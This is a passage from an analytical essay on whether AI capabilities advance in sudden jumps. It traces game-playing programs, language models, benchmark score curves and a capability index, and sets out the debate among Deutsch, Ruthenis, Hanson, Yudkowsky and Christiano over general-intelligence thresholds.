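Results were less favourable in a public contest, the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which set 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation. Ilia Larchenko, Gleb Zarin and Akash Karnatak won with an adapted version of π0.5, described in *Task Adaptation of Vision-Language-Action Model* (2025). They scored 26 per cent, even with credit for partly finished tasks. Contestants could train on recorded examples of every task, so the score on entirely new tasks would probably have been lower.

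Humanoid robots are general-purpose in their bodies as well. With two arms, two legs and human proportions, they could in principle use the tools and workspaces that factories already have. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked for 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, and that they had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and helped to make more than 30,000 cars. Their job throughout was to put the parts into a fixture for welding, which ordinary robot arms also commonly do.

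Robots are also spreading outside factories, but mostly in specialised forms. The International Federation of Robotics reports that sales of robots for professional services rose by 24 per cent in 2025 to almost 250,000. Nearly half of them, 117,000, were for transport and logistics, where a robot doesn't need fingers or legs to do jobs such as carrying shelves around a warehouse.

### How the five measures changed

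A universal computer can do another computer's work by running the right program. No robot can replace every other machine in this way, because a program can't make an arm stronger, longer or able to drill 20 holes at once. This is the main reason a change in design principle did less for machine tools than for computers. Numerical control (1952) and the reprogrammable arm (1961) were both clear changes of principle, but they made only the machine's movements programmable.

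Performance on a given task improved most when manufacturers gave up generality. The Portsmouth machines may have caused a discontinuity in output per worker, but there are no reliable earlier figures to compare them with. Programmable machines became cheaper than specialised ones at different times for different manufacturers, depending on production volume. For example, they suited makers of aircraft parts decades before they suited makers of car engines.

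The range of tasks that machines could do also narrowed at some times and widened at others. Ford's machines became more specialised between 1903 and 1914, and its Cleveland plant became more flexible ninety years later. Robot arms have been able to do many jobs since 1961, but the range of work worth giving them has grown gradually as sensors, grippers and programming have improved.

The economic effects of numerical control took decades to appear. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* compares American industries from 1970 to 2010 by how much their mix of tools exposed them to computer control. The more exposed industries raised output per worker and cut production jobs. Union members largely avoided the job losses, and some other workers went back to school to retrain.

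## AI systems: from one-task programs to general models, 1997 to 2026

AI systems that work with text, images or game moves don't have a robot arm's physical limits, yet for decades almost all of them did only one job each. Researchers first developed training methods they could reuse for many jobs, though each trained system still did only one. Single systems that handle many different jobs came later, mainly from work on language.

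### Game programs and reusable methods

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It searched through enormous numbers of possible moves and scored the positions they led to. People supplied the chess knowledge behind the scores, such as what makes a king safe, and IBM designed chips just for this work. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, point out that such programs need significant human effort before they can tackle any other problem. Deep Blue's win did not start a leap in computer chess. The jump that AI Impacts identifies in its chart of chess-program ratings came ten years later, in 2007, and equalled a little over five years of earlier progress.

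AlphaGo, which the London company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, used neural networks instead of hand-written scoring rules. The networks first learned from records of human games, then from games the program played against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson interpreted this result very differently. AlphaGo Zero still used special features of Go. For example, turning or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of a position, so the program could learn from eight versions of each one.

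DeepMind dropped these special features from AlphaZero, which it announced in December 2017, and used almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero begins with the rules and random play. Its network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of the result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search follows the promising moves further and produces improved probabilities, π. After the game, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce

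(z − v)² − π · log p

where z is the actual result. (The full formula also discourages very large weights.) The part with z and v is large when the network misjudged the result. If it estimated 0.2 in a game that it won, for example, this part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The part with π and p is large when the network gave low probabilities to the moves that the search preferred. A better network makes the next search better, which in turn provides better targets for the network.

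AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. Training was this fast only because 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated the practice games. Four hours on 5,000 chips equals more than two years of work for one chip. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28 against Stockfish and drew the rest, and it won 90 against Elmo and lost eight. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

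The training method worked for three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero also needed the rules, because its search used them to work out the position each move would lead to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a successor, MuZero, that learns to predict the consequences of its moves. One network turns the board or screen into a set of numbers, and another updates those numbers for each move the search tries. The numbers only have to help predict the reward, the best next moves and the final result, so they don't have to describe the board.

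MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same method learned to play 57 Atari video games. Its median score on those games was 2,041, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100. The previous best program had a median of 1,921.

| System | What people supplied | Games the method could learn | Games one trained system could play |
|---|---|---|---|
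| Deep Blue | Rules, chess knowledge and chess chips | None, as people programmed it | Chess |
| AlphaGo | Rules and human games | Go | Go |
| AlphaZero | Rules | Go, chess and shogi | One of the three |
| MuZero | The board or screen, the available moves and the score | Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games | One of the 60 |

The difference between the last two columns matters for claims that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in playing several games with one system. One method played all three games, but no single network did. AI Impacts also questions whether researchers had previously put much effort into improving on that measure. If few had, a sudden gain would be weak evidence that jumps are likely on goals that many people pursue.

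### How language models reduced the switching cost

Early AI programs for practical work took a long time to build and were hard to adapt. In the 1970s, the medical program Mycin diagnosed blood diseases by applying rules its developers had worked out with doctors. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, a history in Communications of the ACM, says that experts and programmers could spend years or even decades building such a system. Rules that made sense separately often gave unexpected results in combination, and rules for one field were of little use in another.

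Machine learning replaced many of these rules with labelled examples. For instance, developers trained a program to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones by giving it reviews that people had already labelled. A translation program learned from sentences paired with their translations, and a question-answering program learned from questions paired with answers. Each program usually had its own design as well as its own data.

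By 2018 researchers could reuse most of a network's training across tasks. They first trained one large network to predict missing or following words in ordinary text, which needed no labels. They then fine-tuned it for a particular task by training it further on labelled examples. In one common method, described in the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), developers add a small new output layer and train it together with the network, whose weights change only slightly. The textbook credits the success of Google's BERT model in 2018 with starting a "gold rush" for larger language models.

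Fine-tuning still required a dataset for every task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) put the usual size at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The network's general knowledge of language could be reused, but each fine-tuned copy was again a program for one task.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could attempt new tasks without changes to its weights. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a language model continues whatever text a user gives it, so the user can describe a task in the text itself. For example, if the text lists several English words with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English word, the most likely continuation is that word's French translation.

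GPT-2 did this badly. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage in conversation, it scored 55 points, more than 35 behind the best fine-tuned system. It correctly answered 4 per cent of a set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with a similar design and 175 billion weights, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. On CoQA it scored 81.5 with only an instruction, 84.0 with one example and 85.0 with several. The best fine-tuned system still scored over 5 points higher. On TriviaQA, a quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3, 68.0 and 71.2 per cent under the same three conditions. The last score was a record for systems that answered without looking anything up, including fine-tuned ones. But GPT-3 did poorly on some other reading tests and on judging whether one statement follows from another.

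So GPT-3 was often worse than a specialised system, but it was much easier to switch to a new task. If a person takes 30 seconds to label an example, labelling 10,000 examples for fine-tuning takes 83 hours. Labelling fifty examples for GPT-3 takes 25 minutes, and writing an instruction takes perhaps a minute. The user also needs no programming skill and no separate copy of the model for each task.

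A language model needs only a description of a new task, whereas a computer needs a new program, but the user has no guarantee that the model will do the task correctly. The range of tasks it can be used for therefore depends on how many errors the user can accept, and has no clear boundary.

Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. Larger versions also gained more from examples in the prompt. The largest GPT-3 scored 30 points higher on CoQA than GPT-2 had little more than a year earlier. The jump looked sudden in large part because OpenAI went straight from GPT-2 to a model more than 100 times larger.

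### Specialised and general systems in mathematics

In mathematics, general models overtook specialised ones within about a year. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school-age contestants six problems, together worth 42 points. In 2024 DeepMind tried two specialised systems on them. AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method, wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 worked only on geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems then solved four of them, earning 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

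In 2025 a version of Google's general language model Gemini worked from the problems in ordinary English. It solved five within the contestants' time limit and earned 35 points, the minimum for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental language model. The improvement from 28 to 35 points amounts to one extra problem, on a different year's paper. The bigger change was that a kind of model that also writes letters and computer code did this without a formal translation or extra days.

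Google gave this version of Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning and provided it with general advice on olympiad problems. Comparisons between models also depended on the number of attempts. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for a related model, compares one attempt by Google's model with rivals' best results out of 32 attempts.

By 2026 AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had not solved. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. It proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports the result and a dispute over credit with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. In November a research system running an unreleased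 Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026). Proof-checking software, which AlphaProof had depended on, verified both results.

The number of Millennium Prize problems that AI has solved can't show how large the advance was, and neither can other counts that start from zero. Tests with a range of scores are more informative, but they can mislead in another way.

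### Steep test scores and a steady trend

Scores on two tests rose especially fast. One was ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. These are ARC Prize's results, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

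FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when the test appeared in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent on a revised version.

General models have also improved quickly at games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty.

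Scores like these can shoot up while the underlying ability rises at a constant rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assume that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α depends on how similar the tasks are in difficulty. When C equals D, the model scores 50 per cent. If the tasks are about equally hard, α is large, and a small gain in capability is enough for the model to go from failing most of them to solving most of them.

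Suppose the best models' capability rises by 0.15 every three months, and two tests both have a difficulty of 3. The tasks in test A are similar in difficulty, with α = 10, while those in test B vary more, with α = 2.5:

| Month | Capability | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 1% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.70 | 5% | 32% |
| 6 | 2.85 | 18% | 41% |
| 9 | 3.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 3.15 | 82% | 59% |
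| 15 | 3.30 | 95% | 68% |
| 18 | 3.45 | 99% | 75% |

The models seem to go from very poor scores to nearly perfect ones on test A in a year and a half, with most of the rise in six months. The same models improve by 7 to 9 points every three months on test B.

The capability of the best real models rose by about 0.55 units a year, close to the 0.6 in this example. Ho and colleagues' method uses no information about dates, so the roughly straight line comes from the data, not from an assumption of steady progress.

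A constant rate of 0.55 units a year could explain the rise on FrontierMath Tier 4 if α were about 10, and the rise on ARC-AGI-3 if α were about 15. Some tests may well have tasks this similar, but the calculation doesn't prove that these two do. Models may instead have improved unusually fast at the skills these tests measure, perhaps because companies trained for them, and an index that averages many skills might not show a jump in one.

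The formula also makes low scores hard to interpret, because a single early score isn't enough to estimate a test's α. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of professional work, from chip design to law, on which the best model scored 12 per cent. At the rate in the example, models would reach 88 per cent in about eight months if the test had the same α as test A, but in nearly three years if it had the same α as test B.

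### How large the jumps were

The combined scale makes it possible to measure the size of advances by AI Impacts' method. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 1.60, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 2.65. This gain of 1.05 units equals about two years of progress at 0.55 units a year, but it took nearly two and a half years.

A larger step came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 2.16 in September 2024, up from 1.81 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months earlier. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability had until recently been rising by 0.352 units a year, so the gain of 0.35 equalled about a year of progress. Since only three months had passed, o1-mini was about nine months ahead of the trend, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

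The ten-year standard is hard to meet in such a fast-moving field. With progress at 0.55 units a year, a single model would have to gain 5.5 units, more than five times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A much smaller gain could still surprise everyone and matter a great deal.

The evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a jump. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend to change slope once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with the rate rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. But in tests on invented data with no speed-up, their method falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. An independent measure also supports a speed-up. The length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, had been doubling every seven months and may have begun doubling every four months in 2024.

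Progress that is steady on the combined scale is exponential when measured by task length. A rise of 0.55 units a year on that scale corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times longer each year.

Google's internal capability index had also risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's newest model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development as a whole. Google has an interest in how people see its progress, but the steady rise agrees with the outside index.

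One company's progress can look much more sudden than the field's. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's new model 53 points on another combined index, 23 more than the company's previous full-size model, which came out more than seven months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already had 53 points, so Google's new model matched the best score but did not raise it.

Every combined index depends on which tests its makers include. The tests in Ho and colleagues' scale lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A single number also can't show that a model is strong at programming but weak with images. On the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI's continuing version of the scale, Gemini 4 Argon was slightly behind GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 instead of level with it. Such differences affect company rankings more than the overall trend.

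### Where specialised models remain

General models have not replaced every specialised one. In October 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page still listed separate models for video, music, interactive virtual worlds and robots. Google evidently finds these models worth maintaining, but the list includes no comparison with general models. The company also offered a general model for creating many kinds of media, so specialised models may not keep the lead in video and music. The evidence for specialised models is somewhat better in robotics, because robots still need training on recordings of physical movement.

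The case for specialised programs is probably stronger in chess, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. Dedicated chess programs were still far better than language models in 2025. The European weather centre ECMWF began issuing forecasts from a dedicated AI model that year, and biologists use DeepMind's AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. Weather and protein models process large sets of physical measurements or molecular data, which writing ability does not help with. The lead of specialised programs may matter less than it once did, because a general system can run them as tools.

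### The five measures applied to AI

Researchers worked out the design principle behind general language models between about 2018 and 2020. The main idea was to train a model once on ordinary text and then describe each task to it in words. Researchers already had this idea at the time of GPT-2, but that model was too weak to make it useful. GPT-2 was similar to early computers that were universal in principle but had too little memory for most work.

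Performance rose quickly on individual tests and much more steadily on the combined indexes. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability fell about sixfold a year, although their estimates for different families of models range from no change to a fiftyfold fall. The cost per task varies widely between models of similar ability. By Artificial Analysis' figures, GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task in September 2026, while GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored only one point lower, cost about $0.74.

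The range of tasks a system could do is the strongest candidate for an abrupt change, as it was for steam engines in the early 1780s. In 2018 a language system typically did the one task its developers had fine-tuned it for. Two years later GPT-3 could attempt dozens without retraining, and it was competitive at some of them. The change looks smoother across the eight sizes of GPT-3 than across released products, and nobody kept a yearly count of tasks that would settle how abrupt it was. The range has since grown to include olympiad problems, video games and research mathematics.

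The effect on the economy is the hardest of the five to judge, because GPT-3 is only six years old. A model that does well on tests does not necessarily do well at real work. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had given six models 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that the models could not yet automate its work.

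## Is general ability a threshold or a matter of degree?

General AI models have improved fairly steadily so far, but that doesn't rule out a jump later. Theorists who expect one often argue that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, just as a computer design is either universal or not. Their opponents see general ability as a large collection of skills that systems acquire gradually. A third view is that a threshold exists, but nothing dramatic has to happen when a system crosses it.

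### Deutsch's jump to universality

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch describes a pattern he calls the jump to universality. People improve a system bit by bit, often for a limited purpose, until one more small improvement lets it cover everything in its domain.

Number systems are a simple example. According to *Book Review: The Beginning of Infinity*, an online summary, the ancient Greek system could not represent numbers above a certain limit. Tallies and Roman numerals have no limit, but large numbers are unwieldy to write. One million takes a million tally marks or, without a new symbol, a thousand Roman Ms. It takes only seven digits in the Hindu–Arabic system, where a digit's position determines its value. Multiplying a number by ten adds one digit, and the same ten symbols are enough for every whole number.

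Writing went through a similar change. Picture writing needs a new sign for each new word, while an alphabet can spell any word made from the sounds it represents. This includes words that nobody has invented yet, according to a review of the book on the website Fourmilab.

Deutsch argues that such a jump requires a digital system, because only a digital system can correct its errors. Suppose each of 1,000 steps in a calculation adds a random error of about 1 per cent. In an analogue machine such as the differential analyser, the errors would typically build up to around 30 per cent. A digital machine allows only certain values, such as 0 and 1, and resets a slightly wrong value to the nearest allowed value after each step, so small errors don't accumulate.

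Each of these systems is universal only within its own domain. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but fractions need extra notation, and a melody can't be written in an alphabet. Anyone who applies the idea of universality to minds therefore needs an argument about what a universal mind would cover.

### Deutsch's argument about minds

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) starts from the claim that all thinking is computation. A universal computer can perform any computation that another computer can. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, given enough time and memory, and that technology can supply both. In an article on the Oxford Martin School website, he also uses universality to argue that general AI must be possible, since a computer could in principle emulate whatever a brain does.

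Deutsch also argues that people are "universal explainers". They guess how something works, criticise the guess and try a better one, and he thinks they can explain any subject this way. In his view, apes and chess programs lack this ability altogether, so giving an AI program more fixed functions will never make it general.

The argument from universal computers doesn't establish this second claim, that the ability to create explanations is all-or-nothing. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody could rewire its neurons in enough detail. If so, apes have the hardware, and only their software differs from ours. Turing's result shows only that hardware can be universal, and a program that could explain some things but not others seems quite conceivable.

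Patel suggested that a cat has a limited form of this ability. For example, it may work out that it can open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle, without having seen another cat do it. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes supply a sophisticated program for moving through unfamiliar surroundings, and that a cat still can't tell a story. Patel also cited a national survey in which more than 20 per cent of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch attributed this to culture and missing knowledge, except in cases of brain damage.

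These replies are consistent, but they make the theory hard to test, because Deutsch can attribute an animal's partial success to its genetic programming and a person's failure to missing knowledge.

### The objection that real computers are finite

No real computer has the endless tape of Turing's universal machine, so strictly speaking none has ever become universal. People are limited in the same way, since they could not grasp an explanation too large for any brain, even if their method of reasoning had no other limits.

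Deutsch replies that limits on memory and time are different from limits on what a machine can compute. More memory lets a computer run larger programs of every kind, whereas no amount of extra thread would let a buttonhole machine do accounts. In Naval's interview *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), he says that visitors from Alpha Centauri might have faster computers with more memory but could not have computers of a fundamentally more powerful kind.

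This preserves the definition, but it doesn't help much to predict what a machine will do in practice. A person with pencil and paper could in principle work through GPT-3's calculations. The model does roughly one multiplication for each of its 175 billion weights every time it produces a word or part of a word. At ten seconds per multiplication, the person would need about 55,000 years to produce one.

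Deutsch's account of prehistory also implies that crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee rapid progress. He thinks early humans could already create explanations, yet they went through hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis because their cultures suppressed new ideas. He expects a better result today.

In 2019 Deutsch wrote that every improvement in AI had come from narrowing what programs could consider, and gave chess engines as his example. Language models don't fit that description, because they became more useful as developers trained them on a wider range of text. But in Deutsch's view, as The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports, people are general intelligences because they choose their own motivations, and nobody can test for this as they would test software. This definition doesn't depend on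 range of tasks, so an AI system could do almost every job and still fall short of his threshold. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to how suddenly AI's range of tasks will grow.

### Ruthenis's all-or-nothing view

Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, claims that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that systems that have it are far more capable than those that don't. This claim about abilities is easier to compare with the evidence.

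Ruthenis offers two analogies for general intelligence. A computer design that just misses being universal is fundamentally more limited than a universal one. In probability theory, a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning lead to a single set of rules that anything reasoning correctly from limited information has to follow. An important ability can therefore be a yes-or-no matter, and there may be only one way to have it. Both examples also have simple foundations, so general intelligence might too.

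Ruthenis identifies general intelligence with the ability to form and use new abstractions. A chess player groups a series of moves into a strategy, and an economist treats a mass of traders as a market. Markets follow different rules from individual traders, so understanding both requires learning two sets of rules. Minds need abstractions because they can't hold the whole world in detail. Since nobody knows in advance which abstractions will be useful, a general mind has to be able to form any of them.

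Ruthenis argued that, by this standard, language models were not general. If a user states that an invented word equals −1 and asks for 3 plus that word, the model correctly answers 2. In Ruthenis's view, the model has learned a pattern with a blank for a variable and fills it in, and it also has broader patterns for solving equations, doing mathematics or discussing philosophy. A large enough collection of patterns would let the model deal with almost any request without forming a new one.

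The predicted jump resembles "grokking", in which a neural network that has memorised its training examples abruptly starts to solve new ones. The machinery for this forms gradually, but the network's performance improves only when it is complete. Ruthenis expects general intelligence to develop in the same way.

The visible jump could come somewhat later, because the new machinery might at first control little of what the system does. Ruthenis compares this to the thousands of years modern humans spent as hunter-gatherers before building civilisations. Developers could in theory study a weak general system during this stage, but it would look much like an advanced narrow one. The stage could also be extremely short. If developers learned to train general reasoning into an already very large model, the model might exceed human ability within the same training run.

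The comparison with universal computers supports this theory less than it seems to. A universal computer runs any program somebody gives it, while a general intelligence has to work out what the program should be. That ability could come in degrees even though the ability to run any program is all-or-nothing.

Ruthenis cited the lack of scientific breakthroughs as a sign that language models were not general, but in 2026 AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics. Either these systems lack general intelligence and original research depends on it less than Ruthenis thought, or they have it and gained it without an obvious jump on the combined capability scales.

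Ruthenis could answer that the systems merely combined existing ideas, or that their general reasoning is still weak. Either may be true, but either answer makes the theory very hard to test before the jump happens. Ruthenis largely accepts this. Inventing a new field of science would be convincing proof of general intelligence, but only a system already far beyond human ability could do that on request.

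### A threshold without a jump

Even if universality is all-or-nothing, progress towards it may be smooth. The traits it depends on, such as how complex and widely applicable a system's learned patterns are, may grow continuously. The system becomes universal when these traits pass a certain level, but it may be only slightly more capable than it was just before.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose each new abstraction that a system forms leads on average to r further useful ones. Starting with one abstraction, the expected total after k rounds is

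1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ

If r is below 1, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − r). If r is 1 or more, it grows without limit.

| r | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 64 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 12 | 173 | No limit |
| 1.10 | 19 | About 152,000 | No limit |

The threshold at r = 1 is real, but systems just below and just above it do almost equally well for the first ten rounds. How sudden the change looks depends on how fast r rises and how long each round takes. A hundred rounds take almost two years if each requires a week of experiments, but less than two hours if each requires a minute of computing.

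Someone who expects a jump can argue that the rounds would be fast. Thinking is quicker than running experiments, and existing data may already contain enough information for many discoveries. AlphaFold is some evidence for this, since it learned from data that biologists had already collected. But collecting that data took decades, and other sciences may not have an equally good supply.

AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. AI already helps researchers build better AI, so a new loop would have to be much stronger than the existing one to cause a visible break. AI Impacts says strong evidence of an unusually fast and persistent loop would change its view.

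### Hanson's case for many small improvements

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence depends on one central ability. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argues that most of the value of tools comes from the more specific ones, and that the same is probably true of mental tools. Academic subjects often reduce to a few simple principles, but organisms and industries improve through many small changes. He says even insects are hard to imitate because they reliably solve many small problems in complicated surroundings.

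Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when a few big advances account for much of it, and he thinks innovation is seldom very lumpy. In records of the best locomotives since about 1800, the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Similarly, the most-cited academic papers in every field receive a fairly small share of the field's citations. But citations are a weak measure of importance, because a paper that transforms a field can receive the same number as a useful survey. Hanson argues more convincingly that a big idea usually needs many smaller ones to make it work.

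How lumpy progress is also affects how much warning people get. Hanson imagines that human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on a single discovery that is equally likely in any year, the chance of it arriving next year is 1 in 200. If it instead takes N separate steps of similar average length, each with the same kind of random timing, the standard deviation of the arrival date is

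200 / √N years

With 100 steps, this is 20 years, or 10 per cent of the expected wait, and the chance of arrival next year is practically zero.

Hanson also expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, which looks very doubtful after the results of 2026. The success of general language models also counts against his emphasis on specific tools. His view of lumpiness has held up better, because the combined capability scale shows no advance anywhere near ten years ahead of its trend. Progress in small steps can still be fast, though, if each step takes a month instead of two years.

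Hanson says that clear examples of large innovations in AI would change his mind, especially if they came from a system's architecture. When he worked in AI, he noticed that good systems usually performed well because of a lot of detailed work, whatever architecture their designers advertised. An architecture that improves results by 10 per cent is worth having but won't cause a jump, while one that improves them a hundredfold could suddenly put one team far ahead of all the others.

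### How Yudkowsky and Hanson read AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, became a test case for this disagreement. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it important that a narrow program had become so strong with components that looked general, because similar components might produce many other kinds of expertise. He later said much the same of AlphaZero. Hanson's *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* quotes a podcast in which Yudkowsky calls AlphaZero strong evidence against Hanson's thesis that AI must advance slowly because it has to repeat the work of human civilisation.

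Hanson replied that success at one task shows little about what a wide range of tasks would require. He also compared the result to one large earthquake, which shouldn't much change estimates of how often earthquakes of each size occur, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. In the 2019 interview he accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He recalled an analysis that found Go programs had improved unusually fast for the time elapsed, but not for the computing power they used.

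Later events partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky was right that fairly general components could produce many kinds of expertise, as language models showed. Their success weakens the claim that each skill needs its own separately designed tool. But although their basic method was simple and general, language models gained their broad range through a series of modest improvements, much as Hanson's view of innovation would suggest.

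### Weaker versions, chimpanzees and humans

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to transform the world quickly but not in a single jump. He argues that a somewhat weaker version of a powerful technology usually comes first, because when many people want a machine, somebody builds a poor one as soon as it is worth having, and others improve it. He therefore expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent in recent decades.

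Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, and the human brain is about three times as large as the chimpanzee's, with a broadly similar structure. Yet people have built cities and flown to the Moon, while chimpanzees make simple tools. No slightly less intelligent species spent a long period running a smaller industrial economy. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest improvement in a mind can enormously increase what it can do.

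Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for science or technology. For most of their history, humans may not have been dramatically better at surviving and reproducing than other apes. A small change towards language and learning from others could therefore greatly improve abilities that evolution had not previously selected for. AI companies are working directly on useful abilities, so Christiano expects them to find weaker versions of these abilities first.

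AI Impacts similarly argues that anyone who had bred animals for human-like success could probably have produced a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a person but somewhat less capable. Humans may also owe their success more to sharing inventions through language than to individual intelligence. Hanson accepts that our ancestors crossed a threshold that let culture accumulate, but he attributes this to modest improvements in existing abilities, such as imitation, and sees no sign of a new brain architecture.

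Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most about how thoroughly people will develop an ability before it becomes powerful. Yudkowsky doubts that companies will recognise and exploit every intermediate stage. Training for one purpose could also produce a much broader ability as a side effect, as selection for survival eventually produced people who could do physics.

Language models offer some support for both sides. GPT-2 gained the ability to attempt new tasks as a side effect of learning to predict text, which fits Yudkowsky's account. But the ability was weak at first, and companies noticed it and spent years improving it, as Christiano would expect.

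The difference in brain size suggests that AI ability could also jump if developers got disproportionately better systems by using more hardware. AI Impacts answers that if hardware brought such large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time their systems approached human ability. A jump would then require these gains to become available suddenly, perhaps through a new algorithm.

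### The "one algorithm" and payoff arguments

Some people suspect that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, partly because evolution arrived at human intelligence fairly quickly, and partly because playing Go may use most of the mental skills needed for other intellectual work. If researchers haven't yet found the algorithm, finding it could cause a jump in AI progress. If deep learning is already the algorithm, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments, which would more naturally lead to gradual progress.

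AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. Even if simple inventions cause discontinuities more often than complicated ones, the chance that any one of them will do so is low. This is a good reason not to assume a discontinuity, but only if intelligence is comparable to past inventions. AI Impacts says it would find the argument for a discontinuity compelling if intelligence were an unusually simple innovation and such innovations tended to cause discontinuities.

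A jump could also happen because an ability becomes much more valuable once it reaches a certain threshold. Boats may improve by a few miles of range each year, but people can settle the next island only once a boat can reach it. AI Impacts argues, as it does about its hypothetical gun, that people will spend more to reach such a threshold early, which offsets much of the gain. But they can do so only if they know where the threshold is, and sailors who don't know the island exists won't pay extra for a boat that can reach it.

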